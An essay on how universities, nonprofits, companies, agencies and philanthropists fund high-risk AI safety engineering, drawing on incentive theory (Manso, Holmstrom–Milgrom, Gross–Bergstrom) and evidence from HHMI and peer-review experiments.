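# Institutional funding models for high-risk engineering research in AI safety

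## What high-risk engineering research is, and how research is paid for

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. One person can do some of it, but other projects need a team of engineers, expensive computing and several years, and may still produce nothing useful. Universities, charities, government agencies, AI companies and private investors all fund these larger projects, on very different terms. Those terms affect which projects researchers attempt and whether outsiders see the results.

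*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety research into four areas: risk assessment (estimating how likely and how severe a harm is), development (building a system that does what its designers specified), control (monitoring a system in use and intervening), and societal resilience (preparing for the failures that happen anyway). It covers only work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than more powerful, and it excludes policy research. Participants in a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, however, had no single definition of "safety", according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some meant the state of the system, some its resistance to attackers, and some its effect on the people around it.

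Reliability is narrower than safety. A reliable system very rarely fails, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a system can reliably do the wrong thing. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the strictest form of reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure while the system is in use. The team of twelve, nearly all at the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, used fictional injuries as a harmless substitute for catastrophe. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors looked for injurious sentences that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on what they found. The team also built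 an interface that suggested which words to swap to fool the classifier. Contractors using it took an average of 13 minutes to find a sentence that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one that fooled the retrained version.

On ordinary story text, though, the original and retrained classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, so that test showed no difference between them. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester therefore needs about three million uses in a row without a failure, and a person or program has to judge every one. Even then, the result holds only for inputs drawn at random from the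 same source, and attackers don't choose their inputs that way. Much reliability work therefore goes into building attack tools, labelling operations, and software that runs them at scale.

### Four features

High-risk engineering research has an uncertain result and depends mainly on a team building something over time, rather than on one person's analysis. "High-risk" refers to the chance that the project fails, not to the danger of the AI system under study. Such research also tends to have large computing or infrastructure costs, and its main output is usually something other than a paper. Projects have these features to different degrees. The Redwood project, for example, used small models and ended in a paper, but it also produced a public tool and a set of attack methods.

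Verification, defined in the Singapore document's glossary as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, illustrates the contrast. Suppose two researchers try to prove that no efficient procedure can check a certain property of large neural networks. They need salaries and time. If they haven't found a proof by spring, they can drop the project or publish a weaker theorem, and the paper is their only product. Now suppose a team spends three years building software that checks the property on models that companies release. Engineers have to write the checker, make it run across many processors, and repair it whenever model designs change. They may learn only in the third year that the method stops working above a certain model size. A paper about the tool is useful, but most of the tool's value comes from other people running it, and they will stop once nobody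 maintains it.

If a tool like that is given away, it is a public good. Many people can use it without paying, so its maker captures little of its value. The working paper *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), links market failure to research with large spill-overs, long time horizons and high uncertainty. The three-year checker has all three. Someone other than its eventual users probably has to pay for it before anyone knows whether it works.

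### Ways of paying

The basic distinction in research funding is who picks the projects. *Modes of Public Funding of R&D* (van Steen, 2012), another OECD working paper, defines project funding as money for an activity that is limited in scope, budget and time and that an agency selects, normally from a written proposal. The recipient chooses the projects under what the paper calls institutional funding.

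A project grant is money for a described piece of work over a fixed period. The funder decides before the work starts, usually on the advice of other researchers (peer review), and the recipient must do the work described and report on it. Project grants in AI safety are small compared with the cost of a three-year engineering effort. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for charitable grants, lists a call on multi-agent safety from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, with awards of up to $1 million over one to two years. It also lists AI Forge, a scheme of NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA, which offers university-led teams about $1.5 million for one year. That would pay several engineers for the year, after which they would need another grant. When NSF (2025) announced the plan that became its X-Labs programme, the official in charge,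 Erwin Gianchandani, said that teams would not need to stop frequently to apply for more money. But project grants can be more flexible than their terms suggest. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, told The Scientist, in *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative, Researchers Respond*, that NSF would typically let her follow an unexpected discovery in a new direction.

Core support is money that an organisation may spend as it judges best. The funder assesses the organisation and its leaders at the start and again at renewal, and has little to approve in between. The recipient must give a general account of its work and succeed often enough to make renewal likely. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received $25.6 million in general support over three years from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Core support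 is useful for engineering because a director can quickly move people off an approach that isn't working, but outsiders may never learn that the approach failed.

With milestone funding, the funder releases money in stages as the team meets agreed technical goals. The most explicit current example is X-Labs, a general science programme on which NSF plans to spend $1.5 billion over the next decade. The NSF solicitation gives a team up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months to organise itself and write its milestones. NSF then decides, on a date fixed in advance, whether to continue or stop the project. Teams that pass this go/no-go point can get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with another go/no-go selection near the end. NSF pays an invoice only after it has accepted a documented milestone, so the team has to deliver a result, whereas a grant holder mostly has to put in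 effort and submit a report. People doing uncertain research must therefore say in advance what success will look like, which is difficult, so NSF lets teams ask to renegotiate their milestones. NSF wants results beyond papers and datasets, which suits engineering well. But it rules out proposals whose main focus is a testbed or a data centre, and some AI safety infrastructure closely resembles a testbed.

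An equity investor gives a company money in exchange for part ownership and, usually, some say in how the founders run it. At each funding round, the investor decides whether to invest based on a guess about what the company will be worth. The founders don't have to describe their research in detail, but they do have to find something to sell, which is a problem if their best idea is a public good. Charitable funders use equity too. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new safety organisations, offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and also makes venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more.

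The remaining way to pay for research involves no application. An AI company's managers can assign some of its money and staff to safety research and reassign them whenever priorities change. The researchers work for the company, which normally owns the results and decides what its staff may publish.

### The organisations

Each form of organisation has a typical funding pattern, but there are exceptions. A nonprofit may rely on project grants, and a university may receive core support from its government.

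A university group consists of a professor, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, funded mostly by project grants. It produces trained people as well as research. In *Team Science needs Teamwork*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes placing graduate students full-time in NSF's new independent teams, with shared goals that would include papers and milestones.

A philanthropically funded nonprofit employs its own researchers and engineers and often depends on one or two large donors. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving has granted Redwood Research, one such nonprofit, more than $70 million over two years. In September 2026 Coefficient also invited founders to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

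A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit with full-time staff, set up to build one tool, dataset or platform that others can use. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) presents FROs as a way to build useful tools that suit neither academia, where careers reward publishable results and small teams, nor companies, which need profit.

An ARPA-style agency is a public funder modelled on DARPA. Each of its programme directors designs a research programme, chooses the teams and may redirect or stop their work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is one example.

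A company laboratory is a research group inside a firm that builds AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It can use the firm's computers to study models that nobody outside the firm has.

A safety start-up is a young for-profit company that hopes to sell safety tools or services, such as testing or monitoring. Investors cover the early costs, and customers are supposed to cover the later ones. Those customers may be the AI companies whose models the start-up examines.

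### Output, accountability, independence

These forms can be compared on output, accountability and independence. Output is the findings, tools, datasets and trained people a research organisation produces, and the use others make of them. Accountability is whether funders, peers or the public can see what the organisation did with the money and act on it. Independence is the freedom to choose questions and publish results even when this goes against the interest of a funder or an AI company.

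These criteria conflict, so a good institution may not score well on all of them. To pass X-Labs' formal test of autonomy, a team must be able to hire, spend and change its technical approach without permission from a parent institution such as a university. The team has less freedom from NSF, which must approve any change of senior staff and pays only for milestones that it has accepted. This makes the team strongly accountable, but it would also put the team in a weak position if its findings were awkward for the agency.

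Accountability can also reduce output, if funders who must justify every failure stop backing projects that might fail. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, made this case for philanthropy in an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies giving. She said that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy has fewer such constraints and so can take on risk. That seems right, but having fewer constraints also means that fewer people are in a position to object when a philanthropist makes a bad bet.

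The Next Web observed that funding from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all traces back to the same handful of AI companies. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. A nonprofit that takes such money may build far more than one that refuses it, but it may also have to criticise the companies that its donors' wealth depends on.

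Funders have tried several ways to address conflicts of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that in early 2025 the couple moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. That removes the private gain, but the money available for giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Coefficient went further with its newer investments in AI and biosecurity companies. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) says that Coefficient will by default donate the equity to a malaria charity, so it will have no more money for its own AI grants if those companies prosper. The Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

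### Kinds of evidence

No one has tested which institutional form is best by randomly assigning similar safety projects to universities, nonprofits and companies, so the available evidence is less direct.

Economic theory can explain why a sensible academic would avoid a project that may yield no paper for three years, but it doesn't show how many academics do so or how much good work is lost as a result. Experiments and comparisons from other sciences come closer to establishing cause and effect, since researchers can sometimes compare similar scientists under different funding rules. However, results from a field such as biomedicine may not apply to AI safety, where a few companies own the most important objects of study.

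Surveys of computing power and staff can show that university groups have less of both than companies, but not whether those groups would build reliable tools with more. Case histories show that a given institutional form can produce a given tool, and often how. But people tend to write up the successes, and nobody knows what the same engineers would have done elsewhere.

Records of grants, papers and software cover many organisations at once, which case histories cannot. They overrepresent work that is easy to count, such as papers, and may miss a well-maintained tool. They are also incomplete. For example, Manifund notes that Coefficient's public database omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient itself had announced. Disclosures and public disputes are the best evidence on independence because they show what happened when interests conflicted. But they exist only where somebody spoke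 up, so an organisation with no disputes on record may be well run or may have kept its staff from speaking.

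## Why academic incentives may discourage such projects: the theory

Suppose an assistant professor wants to build the three-year checker for AI models and needs perhaps six people to do it. She has to win a grant, hire and keep the team, and still build a record that earns her tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period of several years. At each step, the ordinary academic rules make the checker a worse choice than a string of small papers. The rules mostly exist for an understandable reason, which is that outsiders find research hard to judge.

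### Credit, staff and upkeep

Hiring committees in computer science look first at a candidate's papers, especially first-author papers. That works well when a student and a supervisor write a paper together. Redwood Research's project on injurious stories had a team of twelve, and most people who cite it will name only one or two of them. An engineer who spends a year on a labelling interface gets little credit under this system. A doctoral student who expects this would rather be first author of a small paper.

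Students and postdocs are also supposed to leave, since universities exist partly to train people and send them elsewhere. But a student who joins the checker in the third year of her doctorate will leave at about the time the software starts to work, and she may be the only person who understands half of it. Baker, a professor who publishes career advice, says that companies find it a bit easier to keep a stable, integrated team.

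The professor could instead hire experienced engineers, but her grant ends in three years, and a university may have no senior job title for someone who builds software and neither teaches nor leads a group. Pay is also a problem. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap for experienced staff, because a stipend isn't an engineer's wage, but it shows what a talented student could earn elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science isn't structured to support a dedicated team of expensive engineers with enormous computing bills. He was talking about training the largest models, which costs far more than building a checker.

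If the checker works, somebody has to maintain it. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), which is about software engineering research, describes shared infrastructure as work that may not lead to a paper at a leading conference or count towards promotion. This resembles the public-good problem, except that within a university the missing reward is promotion rather than revenue.

Peer review may also discourage risky projects, both before the work begins and at renewal. Reviewers worry about whether a project is feasible, and *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky work won grants less often than others. At renewal, reviewers ask what the last grant produced. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that truly novel research should fail often, so a perfect success rate mainly shows that a funder's grant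 holders are good at paperwork.

### One career and twenty projects

A project can be good for society but bad for the person doing it. Suppose the string of small papers is a safe project that succeeds with probability 0.9 and is worth 1 to society, while the checker succeeds with probability 0.1 and is worth 20. The expected values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the checker is more than twice as valuable on average.

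The professor, however, has a 90% chance of having nothing to show at renewal. If she gets two attempts before the tenure decision, she has an 81% chance of having nothing to show, compared with 1% for a colleague who does two safe projects. She would need seven attempts to have better than even odds of at least one success, which would take 21 years at three years per attempt.

A bigger reward for success helps less when each additional bit of credit adds less satisfaction. If a researcher cared only about her average credit, a working checker would have to bring her more than nine times the credit of success on a safe project, and perhaps it would. But most people value a first secure job more than a second prize. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her credit, the checker would have to bring her more than 81 times the credit.

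A funder who pays for twenty such checkers has about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), provided they succeed or fail independently. The expected total value is 40, against 18 from twenty safe projects, and a single success matches the most that the twenty safe projects could produce. But if all twenty teams rely on the same mathematical idea, they may all fail for the same reason, and the chance of any success falls towards 10%.

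Caution can spread even if no scientist chooses it to advance a career. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models a community in which successful laboratories pass on their habits. Laboratories that do risky work gain credit less regularly, so cautious habits can take over. In the simulations, risk-taking was more likely to spread when risky successes had larger payoffs. The average payoff alone did not determine whether risk-taking spread, because variation in results across laboratories also affected which ones survived.

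### Why not just forgive failure?

The funder of twenty checkers could promise to keep paying every team whatever happens. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why that is difficult. Colleagues elsewhere can see a scientist's publications, but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was. If she has no result after three years, they can't tell whether she attempted something risky or did very little. Some scientists will stop working if the community rewards them regardless of results. Rewarding publication encourages effort, but it also means that scientists who take on risky projects are more likely to go unrewarded.

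In Gross and Bergstrom's worked example, a scientist chooses a level of effort *e* and a level of risk *r*, each between 0 and 1. She gets a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of such a result is *r*. Average output is therefore *er*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and *r* = ½. Gross and Bergstrom then derive the reward rules that scientists would choose for themselves, given that they dislike risking their livelihoods. Output under those rules is about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum. A planner who cared only about discoveries could reach 0.25 by rewarding major results much more, but the scientists would be worse off.

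This helps explain why agencies run special programmes for risky research and then ask applicants what their earlier grants produced. Gross and Bergstrom call this a mixed message, but say it may be a reasonable compromise for people who can check only outputs. In their model, the problem would go away if colleagues could see effort, because colleagues could then pay everyone who did the agreed work the same amount and let the community bear the risk.

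*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov 2025) uses a smaller model to show that worry about reputation doesn't make people cautious if the safe option reveals nothing about ability and observers see failures as readily as successes. Neither condition fits the assistant professor well. The tenure committee will use her small papers to judge her ability, and a failed checker will probably leave no publication. But in the model, making failures more visible reduces caution among people with high reputations, which suggests a remedy. The usual complaint that reviewers punish visible failure may therefore be only half right, because colleagues can more easily distinguish failure from idleness when they can examine the failed work than when they see nothing for three years.

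### Manso's contract for exploration

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks what contract would get someone to try a new method when the person paying sees only success or failure. The article is mostly about company managers, but the model also fits a funder and a researcher. In each of two periods, the researcher can do nothing, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The new method is less likely to succeed at first. If it succeeds, the researcher learns that it is better than the conventional one and sticks with it. If it fails, she switches to the conventional method. Manso calls this plan exploration and repeating the conventional method exploitation.

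To see the logic, let the conventional method succeed half the time. Let the new method have a 35% chance of being good, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise let it never succeed. The two plans then lead to these results:

| Result in periods 1 and 2 | Conventional method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 35% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 32.5% |
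| Failure, failure | 25% | 32.5% |

Exploration gives 1.025 successes on average and exploitation gives 1. A researcher who earns the same amount for each success, and finds both methods equally hard, will therefore explore. But if the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period, exploitation gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes and exploration gives 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, so she will exploit instead.

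The cheapest contract that gets the researcher to try the new method pays nothing for success in the first period. Such a payment would draw her towards the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed early. The funder also learns more by waiting. In the table, someone who tries the new method never succeeds and then fails, so a researcher with that record must have used the conventional method. The contract instead pays for two successes in a row. It also pays for a success that follows a failure, because someone who has just failed still needs a reason to work. As a result, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

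Sometimes the best contract even pays for early failure. If the conventional method instead succeeds 60% of the time and the new one has a 45% chance of being good, exploration makes two successes 1.25 times as likely (45% against 36%) and an early failure 1.375 times as likely (55% against 40%). The early failure is then the better evidence that she tried something new. If the new method is also much more work, the funder does best to pay something for that failure. Part of her reward must still depend on later success, or she could collect the payment by doing nothing.

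A series of one-period contracts can't reproduce this, because each would have to reward that period's result. In the first period, rewarding success encourages the conventional method, while rewarding failure encourages idleness. Manso proves that short contracts always cost more than a long one when the aim is exploration, and that they can't motivate exploration at all if the new method takes enough effort. Short contracts work just as well as a long one for repeating a known method. By this logic, a one-year award like AI Forge's suits an engineering team that already knows roughly what it will build.

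The model still leaves room for feedback and termination. If the funder can judge early results better than the researcher can, the funder has to tell her about them, since the benefit of exploring comes from changing course afterwards. The threat of termination deters both idleness and exploration, so its effect depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to do nothing or to play safe. If she is more tempted to play safe, the funder may need to promise to keep her on after an early failure, even when dropping her would be cheaper. A go/no-go point gives a team information but also threatens its existence. Manso's results support providing the information, but the threat looks dangerous if a first failure is enough to trigger it.

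Promises to tolerate failure are also hard to believe. Manso describes how Bank of America gave one team 25 branches to try out new services and set a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to sell itself to the bank and that too many failures would hurt its acceptance. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40%.

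A model with only two periods and two outcomes has limits. Manso notes that if the new method could bring a very large success early on, the best contract might reward that success immediately. A funder with even a rough idea of what a team is trying can also pay partly for the attempt. Ederer and Manso found in a laboratory experiment that people did explore more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

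### Papers that count and maintenance that doesn't

The researcher in Manso's model has one job and chooses how to do it, but a professor has several jobs, and her university can measure some of them much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard theory of this problem. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may ruin shared machines, and the same reasoning applies to research tools, which are also shared.

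In a simple version, a researcher spends effort *t*₁ on papers and *t*₂ on maintaining a tool. Her personal cost *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) depends only on the total. The employer can measure papers, with some noise, but can't measure maintenance. It pays a fixed salary plus a rate α for measured output, so apart from her salary she maximises

α*t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An hour of maintenance tires her as much as an hour of writing and earns her nothing. Whenever α is above zero, she does no maintenance. The employer, knowing this, chooses α to maximise

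*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*r*α²σ²,

where *B* is the total benefit of the work, *r* is how much she dislikes risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure of papers. If the work has little value without maintenance, the best choice is α = 0, a plain salary with no reward for papers at all. This holds even when papers are easy to count. It does require a researcher who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and who doesn't mind which task she does, which seems fair for many research engineers.

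Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can encourage a task by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. This matters for the checker because nobody has a good measure of software maintenance, but any organisation can stop counting papers. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and give strong incentives only in the first. Academic groups often combine the two by asking the same student to write the papers and look after the code. Hiring engineers on salary to maintain tools, and separately hiring researchers to write papers, is much closer to what the theory recommends.

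Counting papers distorts a professor's work, but it is also one of the few ways outsiders can check on that work. If a laboratory stops publishing, its funder must rely on the managers' account of its progress or find other evidence, such as whether anybody uses its tools.

The distortion may be growing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the multitask theory to AI research and argues that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever reviewers reward. If AI makes papers easier to produce and committees keep counting them as before, researchers would have even less incentive to spend time on a tool.

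### Tenure, fallback papers and LIGO

Tenure already protects academics who fail, and Manso gives it as an example of the job security that exploration needs. He adds that academics usually get several safe years even before the tenure decision. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It followed 12,611 American faculty members and found that they did more novel work after tenure, though fewer of their papers were among the most highly cited.

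However, tenure protects only the professor, and the checker needs six other people. Their salaries come from a grant that must be renewed, and the students among them still need first-author papers. A tenured mathematician can spend ten years on a hard problem at her own risk, but a tenured engineer who does the same with a team risks other people's careers, and a decent supervisor may be more cautious on their behalf than on her own. Tenure is therefore quite a good answer to the argument for research that depends on one person's analysis, but only a partial answer for research that depends on a team.

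The example with 0.9 and 0.1 also assumed that a failed project produces nothing, but real projects usually produce something. Gross and Bergstrom concede that their model ignores this, along with the possibility of running a safe project beside a risky one. They consider getting useful science out of a failed attempt one of the most helpful skills a researcher can have. If 70% of failed checkers still yield a decent paper, the professor's chance of having nothing to show falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, which many people would accept. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) also reports that scientists take more risks than they would if they were simply maximising citations, so they don't seem to care only about safety.

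I think the fallback paper is the best response available to an individual professor, but it helps the paper more than the tool. A team that must be able to publish at any moment will run the experiments that make a good paper and postpone the dull work of making the software run on other people's machines, which is the multitask problem again. Journals can help by accepting a study's design before anyone knows the results, a format called Registered Reports. Gross and Bergstrom expect this to suit surveys, clinical trials and replications better than mathematics or theory. It would probably suit engineering poorly too, since a team that learns from each failed version can't settle its design in advance.

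Universities also take part in some enormous engineering projects, such as LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015. Caltech and MIT run it, NSF funded it for decades, and the discovery paper had about a thousand authors. Gross and Bergstrom explicitly exclude projects of this size from their model because everyone in a huge team can see who is working, which removes the main reason for punishing failure. The same may be true of a six-person engineering team, at least for people in the same building.

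Unlike a professor's group with a three-year grant, LIGO has its own laboratory, its own engineers and a funder that kept paying through many years without a detection. Universities supplied much of the talent, but a separate organisation coordinated the project. LIGO is therefore good evidence that academics can do high-risk engineering research, but only weak evidence that ordinary project grants can pay for it.

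### The argument inside AI safety

People in AI safety have disagreed about universities for years. In 2020 the researcher Gavin Leech argued that academics contribute far more to safety than the field's insiders assume. Leech compared them with the people around effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. In that group, 94 people had posted on its main technical forum since late 2018, and about 37 of them worked on safety full-time. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Few of these academics thought about catastrophic risk, but some studied robustness or ways to inspect what a trained system has learned, and Leech argued that part of this work would carry over to safety.

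Leech valued relevant academic work at only a fifth as much as the same amount of work aimed directly at the problem. Even at that discount, 90,000 academics would match 37 full-time specialists if about 0.2% of academic effort were relevant. The discount is the weak point of this estimate. One commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without the right motive might remove as much as 98% of the work's value, which would raise the required share to about 2%. Another estimated that the movement does around 70% of all the useful work, arguing that the core problems need focused attention.

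Leech may well be right about the total, but an estimate based on headcount can't show whether academics do work that needs a team. The incentive argument predicts thousands of small, partly relevant papers, so Leech's case and the argument about the checker can both be true.

David Krueger's experience fits this theory. In *AI x-risk reduction*, written after accepting a post at Cambridge, Krueger gave several reasons for choosing a university over a company. The main one was teaching, since Krueger guessed that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three in industry. Tenure and the freedom to criticise technology companies also mattered. Krueger also didn't enjoy coding much and preferred to manage, write and give talks, so someone who loved building software might have chosen differently.

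After a year as a faculty member, David Krueger was enjoying the job very much, but he had done less work with large AI models than he wanted. He was limited by a rule against supervising more than eight doctoral students at once, not by money. He expected to spend about $1 million a year in academia, and began to reconsider staying there because he thought donors might support projects of $10 million a year or more. The interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes a group in which seven doctoral students drive their own research. This is a good way to train independent scientists, but it is very different from having seven engineers build one checker.

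An online exchange, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, began with a post arguing that AI safety should become a respected academic field. Its author thought that writing papers would force people to state concrete problems and show concrete solutions, and that the field relied too much on independent researchers. A commenter, Simon, replied that the need to publish pushes academics towards work they can do with current systems and towards subproblems they can solve quickly. The author accepted that this would happen to some extent, but preferred it to a field that could hardly measure its progress.

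Another commenter, Steven, made the most useful contribution. He had drawn up a list of safety projects and found some well suited to universities and others "a terrible fit". He noted that companies and governments, not academic groups, build rockets and ultra-precise telescope mirrors. He also warned against endowing professorships in safety, because universities would take the money and let professors continue their existing work, whereas a grant for a specific professor's project could be judged on its merits. The two sides eventually agreed that founders and funders should choose a home for each project case by case. That seems right, and the theory helps with the choice. A proof, a new definition or a small experiment suits a student who needs a first-author paper, while a tool that takes three years to build and then needs upkeep suits an employer who can keep engineers on salary.

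Leaving the university has its own drawbacks. Krueger complained that the online forums where many safety researchers publish have no settled standards of rigour. He had heard that trends, personality and celebrity have an outsized influence there on which research people admire. Someone replying to him added that, without such standards, researchers gain status by inventing terminology and winning insiders' approval. Transformer describes a community in which funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, so that groupthink can be mistaken for truth. It also quotes researchers who fear that studies of deceptive AI are repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language, in which enthusiasts saw what they hoped to see.

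Defenders answer that rigour is slow and that a new idea may need a rough sketch first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The criticism probably applies more to conceptual writing than to engineering, because outsiders can test whether a tool works. But they can do so only if its makers release it, and a nonprofit whose engineers don't need to publish has less reason to let outsiders examine their work.

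## Experiments and comparisons from other sciences

Economists have tested parts of this theory in other fields, mostly on American biomedical researchers and clean-energy companies. No study has randomly assigned scientists to either long-term support that tolerates failure or ordinary grants, so the evidence on that central question comes from comparisons between similar scientists. Randomised experiments exist for narrower questions, such as how reviewers score proposals.

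### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical charity, funds scientists in roughly the way Manso's model recommends. It chooses a person rather than a project, pays for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. Investigators may change direction without asking. The first review is fairly lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment gets reduced support for a while. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the R01, funds a project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

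Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). Because HHMI picks people who already look exceptional, they compared 73 of its investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 winners of a prestigious early-career prize rather than with average NIH grant holders. The prizewinners had passed a similar contest at a similar age and then relied mainly on NIH grants. The economists also used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators.

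After appointment, HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about 35% more flops, which the study defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment. The subjects of their papers also moved further from their earlier work.

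The extra flops are useful evidence because a charity that was merely good at spotting rising stars should have had fewer of them. But they are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because publishing 39% more papers with the same mix of quality would also have produced about 39% more flops. The share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became big hits rose by about two-fifths (1.96/1.39). That looks more like better research overall than like researchers accepting more failures in exchange for a few more successes.

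HHMI also gives its investigators more money, prestige and contact with other excellent scientists, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from tolerance of failure. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't reveal. The investigators were elite biologists with their own laboratories, so the findings may not apply to engineers building a shared tool.

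Myers and Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's length and size in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They asked American academics how hypothetical grants, with length and size varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. The effects were generally small. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently with a real grant. Still, they suggest that giving the assistant professor in the earlier example five years instead of three wouldn't help much before her tenure decision.

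Small grants meant to encourage exploration may discourage it. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) discuss the R21, an NIH grant that is smaller and shorter than the R01. Researchers often use an R21 to prepare an R01 application, so they have a strong reason to publish something quickly. An AI safety funder could easily create the same pressure by offering a one-year exploratory award, with larger grants for those who show results.

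### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) points out that HHMI's good results don't imply that NIH peer review penalizes risk. Scientists might avoid risky work because they expect reviewers to dislike it, even if the reviewers don't. Testing whether reviewers penalize risk requires looking at their decisions.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormonal diseases. The organisers recruited 142 faculty members, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The proposals were anonymous, and the evaluators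 worked alone.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so this effect is causal. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large gap given a standard deviation of 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists see more flaws. If that is right, a funder that sends the proposal for the three-year checker only to verification experts will get well-informed reviews but low scores, and the checker may lose to a proposal whose reviewers knew less about its subject.

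The better-known result, on novelty, is much less secure. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. With other features held constant, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But novelty can't be randomly assigned, since it is part of the idea being proposed. Without the statistical controls, the gap was only 0.25 points and could easily have been chance.

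Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls reveal a penalty that differences in quality had hidden, and adding more controls did not remove it. They may be right, but the estimate rests on 689 of the 2,130 pairs. Each proposal had about 14 evaluators, so those pairs correspond to only about 50 proposals, which is few for an analysis that also adjusts for individual keywords. The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while among ordinary proposals a little more novelty raised the score. The evaluators may also have been right to mark down the most novel proposals, since Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

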